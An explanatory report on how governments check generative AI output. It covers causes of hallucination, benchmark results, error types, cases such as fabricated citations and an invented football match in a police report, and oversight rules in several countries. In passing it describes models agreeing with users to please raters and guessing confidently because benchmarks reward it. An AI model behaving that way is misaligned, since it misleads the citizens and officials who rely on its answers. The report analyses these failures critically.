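# Checking generative AI in government services: how agencies catch false output, and whether the time savings survive

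## What goes wrong with generative AI in public services, and what does checking it involve?

Public agencies use generative AI, software that composes new text, images or sound on request, to answer citizens' questions, advise front-line staff, summarise case files and write records. Most of these tools run on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. Agencies are drawn to them partly because they are short of staff. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of tests for comparing language models for German public administration, notes that Germany had about 5.4 million people in public service in 2024 and that more than a million of them will probably retire by 2030.

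Generative AI tools sometimes produce statements that are false, or that their sources do not support, but that read like fact. These are usually called hallucinations. Someone therefore has to check the output, which takes time, and agencies usually bought the tool to save time.

### How a language model comes to produce a falsehood

To write a reply, a language model predicts how likely each possible next word is from the words so far, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats this until the reply is complete. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes the two stages in which developers build such a model. In pretraining, they adjust the model on an enormous body of existing text until its predictions fit that text well. In fine-tuning, they adjust it again, typically towards the replies that human raters prefer.

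Neither stage teaches the model to look anything up. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the model produces a plausible continuation of the text, which is still fluent and confident when the model has no answer to draw on. Fine-tuning can also bias the model towards agreeing with the user, because raters tend to like agreement. If a claimant writes "I can still apply in March, can't I?", the model may say yes even if the claimant is wrong.

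Cleaner training text would not cure the problem, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A model assigns a probability to every possible text, so anyone can use it to sort texts by labelling the likely ones valid and the unlikely ones false. A pretrained model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when sorting this way. (The proof assumes that the model's probabilities broadly match how often things occur in its training text, which pretraining tends to bring about.) Where the truth follows a pattern, as in spelling, the model sorts well and errors are rare. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so only repetition in the training text helps. In a simplified setting, the share of hallucinated answers is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training.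 If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This suggests that generative AI in public services is more likely to be wrong about local details than about widely published national rules. The rules of a national pension appear on thousands of pages, but the closing date of one council's hardship fund may appear on only one, and it may change every year.

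Later training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, blame the survival of the rest partly on how the industry keeps score. Most standard tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always answers outranks one that sometimes declines. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a striking pair of results from a test of factual questions:

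| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, though it gives almost three times as many false answers. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmarks, but the incentive to guess is real. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on four leading models of the time, generating two answers to each question and withholding the answer if they disagreed. Wrong answers fell for all four models, but so did right ones (for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 71% to 61%), so a developer who looked only at the accuracy score would have rejected the remedy.

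Whether hallucination can be eliminated depends partly on how it is defined. OpenAI says it is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it across all possible inputs. Either way, agencies face a tradeoff, because a tool that often declines to answer will state few falsehoods but leave many people without an answer.

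### How often it happens

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) is the 2026 measurement closest to government work. It used an AI model to write 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK, the UK government's website, and put a large sample of the questions to 11 models that had no web search. Software then split each reply into single claims and compared each one with the reference answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many of the reply's claims the reference supported and whether there were enough supported claims to match the reference in number.

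Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. The medians were higher, from 0.86 to 0.96, so the typical reply was good, but a minority were bad enough to lower the average. The models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the questions. Their replies were also wordy, making on average 5 to 17 more claims than the reference.

These scores are not error rates, because a true claim missing from the reference could count against a model. There are also signs that the judge, a small AI model, was lenient. For the median reply from Claude 4.5 Haiku to score as it did, the judge must have accepted at least six in every seven claims, although that model's replies averaged 17 more claims than the references. Some of the extra claims were repetition, and the judge may have wrongly accepted others. For an agency, the spread of scores matters most, because an average of 0.87 doesn't show which replies are bad.

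Those models date from 2025 or before, and newer ones recall more. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the model-testing company Artificial Analysis updated in October 2026, tests factual recall across law, health, business and other fields. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. The questions are deliberately hard, so the 12% is not a forecast of the error rate for queries about benefits.

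The same test includes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct. The lowest rate among the large models is 4%, for versions of Google's Gemini 4, but this does not mean that 4% of all their answers were wrong. Calculated the same way, the rate for Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the best net score, is above 50%. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it declined.

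### Four ways for an answer to be wrong

To distinguish the errors, suppose a council runs a Winter Heating Grant that pays £300 to households that have an income under £20,000 and apply by 31 January. People in supported housing cannot claim it because their landlord receives the money on their behalf.

Fabrication is the error most people have in mind. For example, a woman asks how to apply late, and the reply directs her to form WH7, which doesn't exist.

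An omission error is an answer or summary that contains only true statements but leaves out a condition, exception or fact that changes its meaning. Here the reply correctly gives the £300 and the income limit but leaves out the 31 January deadline, so the woman who relies on it applies in February, when it is too late.

In a wrong-source error, the reply puts the grant at £250 because the tool used last year's page or a neighbouring council's. The sentence matches a real official document, but the wrong one.

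The last error is applying a general rule to someone it doesn't fit. For example, a man in supported housing gives his income and asks whether he can claim. The tool wrongly answers yes because he earns less than £20,000, a rule that holds for most people who ask.

Answers from the CitizenQuery test show the same faults, though the categories are not always distinct. The Open Data Institute, a London research body that worked on the test, published several of these answers. Llama 3.1 8B's answer wrongly listed a court order as essential for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Qwen3-32B's answer to a pregnant woman included a maternity grant that Scotland does not offer. The same model gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without first establishing the charity's legal form, which determines both the return and the date.

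Some of these four errors are much harder to catch than others. A search for form WH7 finds nothing, which exposes the fabrication. A checker who looks quickly at the source for the £250 figure will miss the error unless they also check the date on the page. They can tell that the man in supported housing got the wrong answer only if they know his circumstances. Omissions are probably the hardest to catch, because there is no suspicious sentence to look up and the checker must already know what should be there.

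### Where the tools enter a service, and who could catch an error

Some tools answer the public directly, such as GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant for questions about its own guidance. Only the citizen can catch a mistake when reading the answer, and they asked because they did not know it. Officials can test the tool before launch or review its answers afterwards. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a review of answers to 1,338 questions in a study of the assistant inside the government's app. That kind of review improves the next version but does not help anyone who has already acted on a bad answer.

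Other tools advise staff. A call handler or benefits adviser types in a question, reads the reply and then speaks to the citizen. These staff are trained and may catch an error before it causes harm, because they may know the rule, may open the source page, and can ask the caller for details the tool didn't have. How much this protects citizens depends on whether the adviser has the time and inclination to question the reply while the caller waits.

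The tools also summarise or write case documents, such as a digest of a 200-page file, a note of a social worker's visit or a draft decision letter. The official who was present or has read the whole file is best placed to check them, but a summary is meant to spare someone from reading the file. Later readers, such as a manager, a new caseworker or a tribunal, are even less able to check the document because they often have no memory of the events. The person it describes may never see it.

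### The vocabulary of checking

Technical checks begin with the design of the tool. Most government tools that answer questions about rules use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which the tool finds passages in approved documents and writes its answer from them. This addresses the cause that Kalai and colleagues describe, because the answer no longer depends on how often a fact appeared in training. Groundedness is the degree to which an answer says only what the retrieved sources support. It is worth measuring, but it doesn't capture every error. In the heating grant example, a groundedness check would catch the invented form but miss the £250 from last year's page and the omitted deadline.

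Human review means that a person checks AI output and can change or reject it. Official documents usually call this a "human in the loop". One form is pre-release review, in which a person checks an output before anyone acts on it. In a sampling audit, staff instead check a random share of outputs, usually after use, to estimate how often the tool makes errors. Agencies have arranged staff review in several ways, and the choice affects how many errors it catches and how much staff time it takes.

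Reviewers make mistakes by relying on AI too much or too little. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI output, including in cases where the person would have been right alone. Underreliance is rejecting correct AI output. A reviewer who distrusts everything will avoid overreliance but will reject a lot of correct output and save no time.

The residual error is the share of outputs that are still wrong when they reach the citizen, after review. If a tool gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and reviewers correct 6 of them, the residual error is 4%. If the reviewers also introduce errors into 2 correct answers, it is 6%. An agency that publishes only its tool's accuracy, or only the fact that a person reviews each output, has not reported its residual error.

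### Time saved on a task and time saved by an agency

Gross time saving is the time saved on a task before subtracting the time spent checking and correcting. Net time saving is what remains after subtracting all checking, correcting and later repair, whoever does that work. Often the person who repairs a mistake is not the person who saved the time. A caseworker who sends a faulty letter may count the minutes saved in writing it, while a complaints officer spends an afternoon months later dealing with the consequences.

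Even a net time saving on one task may not increase how much work an agency completes. If letters take up a tenth of a caseworker's 37-hour week and a tool halves that, it frees less than two hours. Cases that are waiting for a doctor's report will wait just as long as before. If the saved time comes in five-minute gaps between phone calls, caseworkers cannot use it to close another case, and it is lost unless they have other useful work that fits. The OECD chapter *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, which covers all kinds of AI, finds that AI makes individual workers more productive but that evidence linking this to wider gains for organisations is weak. It says this is partly because AI cannot yet do some tasks and many organisations and workers are not ready for it.

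### Why errors weigh more in government

People who need a disability benefit, a visa or a school place usually have to deal with one office that has power over the outcome, whereas a customer who gets bad answers from a shop can buy elsewhere. The OECD therefore concludes that governments owe a greater duty of care than companies do, especially in areas such as welfare benefits, immigration control and law enforcement.

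The losses from a wrong answer can be hard to reverse. Many benefits pay nothing for the months before a claim, so someone wrongly told that they do not qualify loses money that a later correction may not restore. There is usually a time limit for challenging a decision, and a claimant who gets the wrong date from a chatbot can lose the right to appeal. In the United States, voter registration deadlines and postal ballot procedures differ between states and counties, and States United's *AI and Elections* warns that a voter who relies on an answer for the wrong state or year can also miss a deadline or send in an incomplete application.

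Majithia and colleagues describe the likely harm from a wrong answer to a citizen's query as severe and "likely invisible". One example from their test concerns Guardian's Allowance, a UK payment for people who bring up a child whose parents have died. According to the Open Data Institute, GPT-OSS-20B's answer restricted it to guardians of a child who has died. If a grandmother raising an orphaned boy believed that answer, she would not apply, and the agency would have no claim, refusal or complaint on file to show that anything had gone wrong.

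## What has happened when false output was not caught?

The errors that reach the news have mostly been ones an outsider could look up, such as an academic paper that does not exist or a football match that nobody played. The cases below come from Australia, Canada, the US, South Africa and the UK, and they differ mainly in at what point checking failed. In some, apparently nobody looked up the references. In others, an official approved a text without comparing it with its sources, or several people each assumed that someone else had compared them. New York City left it to the public to check its chatbot's answers.

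### Nobody looked up the references

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited nonexistent academic papers and attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

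In a letter of apology to the department (DEWR), Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", without mentioning AI. The department had not noticed the errors either. Emails it later released show that a journalist alerted it after hearing from a welfare academic. A deputy secretary then asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day.

Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the department put a new version of the report online in October 2025 and had to replace it again in February 2026. AI may have saved the consultants time, but an academic, a journalist and senior civil servants spent some of theirs on getting the report corrected.

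A similar problem occurred in a Deloitte report for a Canadian provincial government on the province's shortage of nurses and doctors. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, found that the Deloitte report cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. Real names make a fake reference harder to spot, because a quick search for the author brings up a real expert.

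More recently, in June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published funding notices for the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program that required every grantee to teach "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works. The notices used seven footnotes to support the idea. Two counties and two health and education groups sued in July, as Education Week (2026) reported, and one of their lawyers looked up all seven. Two of the articles did not exist. Three more had real authors, but the journals named in the footnotes had never published them.

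Those three authors had published similarly titled work elsewhere, but it did not support the department's claims. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), which reviews the court documents, gives the example of a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. HHS had cited it on "adolescent sexual decision-making". A checker who confirmed only that an article like this existed would have accepted the footnote.

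Crosscheck also points out that the false footnotes appeared where supporting evidence was required but likely to be scarce. By law, three quarters of the programme's money must go to approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and HHS had conceded in its notice that standards for teaching body literacy barely existed. If someone did ask a language model for supporting studies on this topic, it would be likely to invent them.

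Nobody has shown that AI produced the errors in HHS's footnotes. Judge Christopher Cooper inferred AI use from the pattern of errors, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", and HealthDay (2026) reports that HHS did not answer a request for comment. In August, his *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from carrying out much of the policy until a final ruling. The footnotes were only part of his reasoning. NOTUS's *Judge Blocks Trump's Abstinence-Only Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* reports that he declined the grantees' request to restore money that HHS had already cut.

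HHS could probably have looked up the seven references in an hour or two. The department also had a warning the year before, when The Washington Post found that the White House's "MAHA Report" on children's health, led by HHS's secretary, cited several studies that did not exist.

Lawyers have a personal duty to check what they file in court, but this has not always been enough either. In November 2026 the US Justice Department's ethics office found that two department lawyers had broken professional conduct rules by misusing AI. One had also made false statements to a court about it, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), which relays Bloomberg Law's reporting.

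### An official approved the text without comparing it with its sources

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft national policy on AI for public comment. DLA Piper (2026) notes that at least 10% of the academic sources in the draft's reference list were fictitious. Cabinet had approved the draft before publication, on 25 March and 1 April according to Nozulela (2026).

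Cabinet approval is a political check, in which ministers decide whether they support a policy. Nobody expects them to check its references, but each approval makes a document look more thoroughly checked than it is. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, as saying the most plausible explanation for the fake sources was that "AI-generated citations were included without proper verification".

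Reporters at the news site News24 discovered the fictitious sources, according to ITWeb, and Malatsi withdrew the draft 16 days after publication. The episode was embarrassing because the policy was about AI, but nobody had yet had to follow it. Publishing it as a draft was a fairly effective check, although the department lost the whole document because of problems in its reference list.

Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, applied for permanent residence in Canada while working as a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University. In February 2026 the immigration department, IRCC, refused her on the grounds that her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The duties listed in the refusal letter included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, according to a Toronto Star report retold in *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell,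 2026). Adé had never done such work or mentioned it in her application.

According to the passages of the Star's report in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the letter carried a disclaimer saying that the department had used generative AI to support processing, that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision. Adé's lawyer was shocked that any human being could have made the decision. Anyone who compared the letter with her employment documents would have seen the mismatch within seconds. It isn't clear what the officer looked at or where the duties came from. The tool may have invented them or taken them from someone else's file.

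On paper, IRCC had a stricter rule than requiring officer review. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), an IRCC briefing note from the same month, states that the department does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". But it also lists "creating summaries" among the department's uses of generative AI, and records that staff had just received an internal chatbot for tasks such as summarising and analysis. These statements are consistent only if a summary of an applicant's file does not count as support for the decision.

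IRCC rates AI summaries as low risk and AI that informs decision-makers as medium risk. In Policy Options, Canadian academics Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart argue that this difference disappears once an officer decides on the basis of a summary. If the invented duties in Adé's case did come from a summary, her case is a good example.

IRCC reopened the file after Adé's lawyer asked it to reconsider. Adé was lucky that the error in her refusal letter was absurd and that she had a lawyer. If the letter had called her a research assistant instead of a research fellow, the refusal might have looked reasonable, and an applicant without legal help might have accepted it.

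Officers may also have little time to verify anything. An immigration lawyer interviewed for New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each application for temporary residence. That is not enough time to check a summary against a thick file. Adé applied for permanent residence, so the figure does not apply to her case.

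### Nobody owned the check

West Midlands Police in England had several layers of checking, and a false statement got past all of them. In autumn 2025, Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at sports grounds, considered whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa. On 16 October the group followed the police's recommendation and advised Aston Villa to give them no tickets. After heavy public criticism, the group met again on 24 October, and the police gave it a written report stating that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, and the claim came from a search the force had run with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

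Police forces have a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material. Sir Andy Cooke, chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Letter from HMICFRS to Home Sec re WMP* (2026) that some of the report had bypassed this structure and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the document. Officers at the most senior level of the force nevertheless approved it. The panel's chair had asked for "robust" information, but the panel did not test what it received. The Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary inquiry report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), accepts that panel members would not have wished to second-guess a partner organisation, but criticises them for failing to challenge the evidence. Both the senior officers and the panel could assume that someone before them had checked the facts.

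The use of Copilot was also unauthorised, and staff did not initially tell the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about it. He told MPs in December that the match came from "social media scraping", and in January that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in writing six days later. A rule that staff must check AI output does little good when reviewers don't know that a document contains any.

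The invented match was only one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed. Four of them show the range:

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024 | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw innocent members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
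| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment, as officers had come to see the visiting fans as the main danger and gave too much weight to whatever supported that view. It is hard to say how much of the fault lies with AI. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that Copilot also produced some key claims about Amsterdam, but others apparently came from exaggeration or muddled accounts of what the Dutch police had said. A phone call to the Dutch police could have exposed several of these claims, whatever their origin.

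Outsiders forced the matter into the open. The Sunday Times reported in November that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of the report, and MPs then questioned Guildford about the match. According to The Jewish Chronicle, he admitted the error but called the information "irrelevant". Someone involved later told Cooke's inspectors that the information was "an AI hallucination".

The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because the panel decided eight days before it received the report. However, Copilot may have contributed, because the police had sent the chair a letter on 10 October that included some claims from an AI search. Guildford retired in January 2026. In August the police watchdog, IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI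 searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

### The public was left to verify

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions, and no official checked the answers before users received them. According to VICE, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested the bot in 2024 and received answers falsely stating that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Other answers advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy.

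Leaving users to verify answers works especially badly when a wrong answer benefits them. An employer who reads that he may keep his waiters' tips has little reason to check, and the waiter who loses the money never sees the conversation or knows that a chatbot was involved.

The city knew about this kind of risk. In a panel discussion quoted by The Markup (2024), Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, mentioned a lawsuit over an Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," he said. On the same panel, an executive from a company that worked on the tool recalled that Kim's team always asked "How do we get to yes?" and did not want concerns to slow things down. The city left the bot online after the reporters published their findings.

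The bot was still there almost two years later, when a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and presented it as an example of wasted money (City & State, *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*, 2026). Its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. When The Markup (2026) covered Mamdani's decision to end it, the city did not yet have a date for taking it down. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had managed the much larger digital programme that included the bot poorly, after spending $100 million on it.

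### Who was harmed, and which errors stay hidden

Adé's refusal, the MyCity answers, the childcare error reported in GOV.UK Chat and the false entries in social work records matter most for people who use public services. The HHS notices affect teenagers indirectly, by determining which local classes get federal money. An invented footnote in a policy document, as in the South African draft and the two Deloitte reports, does not by itself deprive anyone of a payment or a permit. The Maccabi fans did lose their chance to attend a match, though it is unclear how much AI contributed to that.

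Invented references probably appear in so many of these cases because they are easy to prove. A journalist can search for a title in a minute and publish the result. None of these cases arose from an omission, but omissions are harder to spot, so this is weak evidence that they are rare.

Journalists, academics or opposing lawyers exposed most of these errors. Errors that staff catch first, such as a false sentence a caseworker deletes before sending a letter, don't make the news, and nobody knows how many there are. The public cases therefore don't show that agencies' own checks never work.

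The cases also don't show how often errors occur. Suppose a department sends 50,000 letters written with AI, and one wrong letter reaches a newspaper. The number of wrong letters could be one or 2,000. The proportions within the documents, such as five bad footnotes out of seven, don't help either, because those documents attracted attention for being bad. To find the error rate, an agency needs to audit a sample of all its letters, including those nobody complained about.

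## What do the rules require agencies to check?

The US, the UK, the EU, Canada and Australia all have rules or guidance on how public bodies use AI, but none specifies how many outputs an agency should sample or how many may be wrong. The strictest duties apply to decisions about people, such as refusing a benefit. Much generative AI work happens before such decisions, when a tool summarises a file or answers a question, and the duties for that work are weaker or don't apply.

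### Which uses the American rules cover

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how US federal agencies use AI. Its memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, replaced an earlier one in April 2025, and government auditors were still applying it in September 2026. It covers generative AI and other kinds of AI, but not national security systems.

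The main protections in OMB's rules apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, safety or access to government services. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including decisions on benefits, risk assessments of people seeking to enter the country, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision.

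Whether a use of AI counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". Suppose a benefits officer reads a two-page AI summary of a 200-page file and refuses the claim. If the officer read nothing else, the summary was surely a principal basis for the refusal. But the agency could reply that the basis was the officer's own judgement, and OMB accepts that AI can play a part in a listed type of decision without being high-impact. The agency decides this itself, without needing OMB's approval, but it must record its reasons for exempting a listed use and publish a summary of them.

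Agencies can interpret the "high-impact" label narrowly, as federal hiring shows. OMB's list of high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening and hiring. But in August 2026 OPM, the government's personnel office, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Canada's immigration department made a similar distinction when it banned using generative AI to support decisions but allowed it to write summaries.

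It is even less clear whether the strict rules apply to public chatbots. A chatbot that explains a grant doesn't decide who gets it, so an agency can plausibly argue that the rules don't apply, even though a wrong answer may stop an eligible person from claiming the grant. Someone who disagrees could point out that OMB's list also mentions the "ability to apply for" critical services.

### What a high-impact use requires

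Before launch, the agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in real use. If a vendor won't share the model or its data, staff can ask the tool questions and study the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the quality of the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and how the expected benefits compare with the existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

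The assessment must include direct costs and any expected savings, but OMB doesn't say whether agencies should count the time staff spend checking output. An agency could therefore report the time saved without subtracting the time spent checking, and still complete the form.

Once the tool is in use, the agency has to monitor it through testing and "periodic human review", where feasible. This is the closest the memo comes to requiring a sampling audit, but it sets no minimum sample size or frequency. The agency must also train the staff who use the tool and give the public a way to comment on it where appropriate.

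Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable. This does not require a person to read each output before anyone acts on it. OMB sensibly justifies some of this flexibility by noting that an automatic safety system may have to act before anyone could approve it. The same wording applies to refusal letters, which are rarely so urgent.

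Agencies should give people affected by a decision made with AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and can use their existing appeals process for this. The required practices don't include telling people that AI was involved, so someone whose claim is refused because of a faulty summary may appeal without knowing where to look for the mistake. OMB also states that the memo creates no rights for the public. A claimant would therefore need another law to challenge an agency for skipping the checks.

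The memo allows two exemptions. Pilots of "limited scale and duration" do not have to follow the minimum practices in full, but the memo doesn't define either limit. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after concluding in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. This is awkward because the same officer's duties include promoting AI adoption. The internal policy of the IRS, the US tax agency, gives one role the power both to certify high-impact pilots that skip one or more of the practices and to overrule staff who say that a listed use is not high-impact.

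In December 2025, OMB added a memo on language models in response to a presidential order against "woke" AI, and parts of it bear on hallucination. Models must put accuracy first and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", as Government Executive (2025) reported. Kalai and colleagues found that the industry's benchmarks reward guessing, which works against this requirement. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report models that break the rules. Vendors must supply documents that include scores on tests of accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Agencies still need their own tests, because a vendor's score on a general test is a poor guide to how often its model will get one agency's housing rules wrong.

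### What an agency must keep

To work out how many errors reviewers catch, an auditor needs both the AI's draft and the version that went out. Federal record-keeping rules don't guarantee that agencies will keep both.

Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, released in August 2026, using an AI tool does not by itself create a federal record (reported by Graham, 2026, in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Whether the material is a record depends on what staff do with it, for example whether they rely on it in a decision, circulate it or save it in an agency system for official use. An AI summary of a meeting becomes a record once someone sends it to colleagues, but a log of prompts and answers that an employee keeps only as a personal reminder is probably not one.

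Uncirculated preliminary drafts can also fall outside the definition of a record. Even where a draft is a record, it may count as an "intermediary" one, which the agency can destroy once it has created the next version. Suppose a caseworker deletes a false sentence from an AI draft and sends the corrected letter. The letter stays on file, but the evidence that the tool made an error and the caseworker caught it may be lost. The National Archives allows agencies to keep more than this, but an agency that wants to measure how well its reviewers catch errors has to decide in advance to save the drafts.

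### How the other governments compare

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts passed by a legislature. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, but the Act exempts some systems that only carry out a preparatory task, an exemption that may cover many summarising tools.

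These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for benefits, migration and the other listed uses. The delay did not cover the separate duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so it is broader than the American "principal basis" test. Departments score each system on a questionnaire that assigns one of four impact levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The government's separate guide on generative AI is not binding. Australia's policy for government AI use relies more on management than on review of outputs. Under it, agencies name responsible officials, publish statements about their AI use and assess the impact of riskier uses.

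The UK's AI Playbook, published in 2025, advises departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. The playbook is guidance, but central departments must publish a transparency record for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with the public directly.

| | US | UK | EU | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding?** | Yes, on federal agencies | Playbook no; transparency records yes, as government policy | Yes, as law; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 | Directive yes, on most departments; generative AI guide no | Yes, on most federal agencies |
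| **Uses covered** | AI that is a principal basis for significant decisions | Playbook: all AI; records: tools that affect or deal with the public | Listed high-risk uses | Systems that make or assist administrative decisions | All AI, with more duties for riskier uses |
| **Who must review** | Not specified | Department decides | Competent, trained staff with authority | An official, at the top two impact levels | Named officials answer for uses, not for each output |
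| **Before or after release** | Either | Either | Oversight during use | Before, at the top two levels | Not specified |
| **Testing** | Before launch and during use | Advised before launch and during use | Developer tests and declares accuracy | Before launch, then monitoring | Impact assessment for riskier uses |
| **Logging** | Public list of uses; outputs if they count as records | Published record for each covered tool | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Records of automated decisions | Internal register of covered uses |
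| **Are citizens told?** | No individual notice required | Through published records | Yes, if a listed system helps decide their case | Yes, before the decision | Through general public statements |
| **Appeal** | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | Existing routes; data protection law covers fully automated decisions | Right to an explanation of some decisions | Department must explain existing routes | Existing routes |

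A published record can meet the requirement to describe human review without showing that the review works. *Ask Ops Chatbot*, a DSIT transparency record from December 2024, describes a prototype that answers Cabinet Office staff's questions about leave, expenses and other personnel matters. The prototype was still in testing and posed much less risk than a benefits tool. The record openly discusses the risk of hallucination and lists several precautions. The tool retrieved its answers from the department's own guidance, used separate software for arithmetic, and was instructed to reply "No answer found" when the guidance didn't cover a question.

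Users were expected to do the rest of the checking by opening the cited guidance and confirming each answer. The prototype gave the document's location in plain text, without a link. A user who checked answers this way would save the time spent finding the right page but not the time spent reading it.

The record's "model performance" entry describes how the developers wrote the tool's instructions but gives no error rate. The team planned to collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a measure called "current user happiness". These ratings may miss false answers, because an employee who is wrongly told that they have three extra days of leave would probably give a thumbs-up.

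### What the rules leave open

None of these texts sets a standard for how good a reviewer must be. The EU comes closest, because it requires competence and mentions the risk of trusting a system too much. But an agency can meet a training requirement by sending everyone on a course, without testing how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

The rules also don't specify how much time a reviewer should get. One agency might give officers 20 minutes to compare each AI-drafted refusal letter with the file, while another using the same tool expects them to approve one letter a minute, which hardly leaves time to open the file. Both could truthfully report that a trained official reviewed every letter.

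The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems and makes developers declare what they measured, but it sets no acceptable error rate. A single national limit would make little sense, because a 2% error rate might be tolerable in a tool that suggests categories for incoming emails but terrible in one that summarises asylum interviews. Governments could still require each agency to set a limit for each tool, publish it and report the residual error against it. Without a limit, an agency has no agreed point at which to switch a tool off. OMB tells agencies to plan how to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what that level is.

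### What auditors have found

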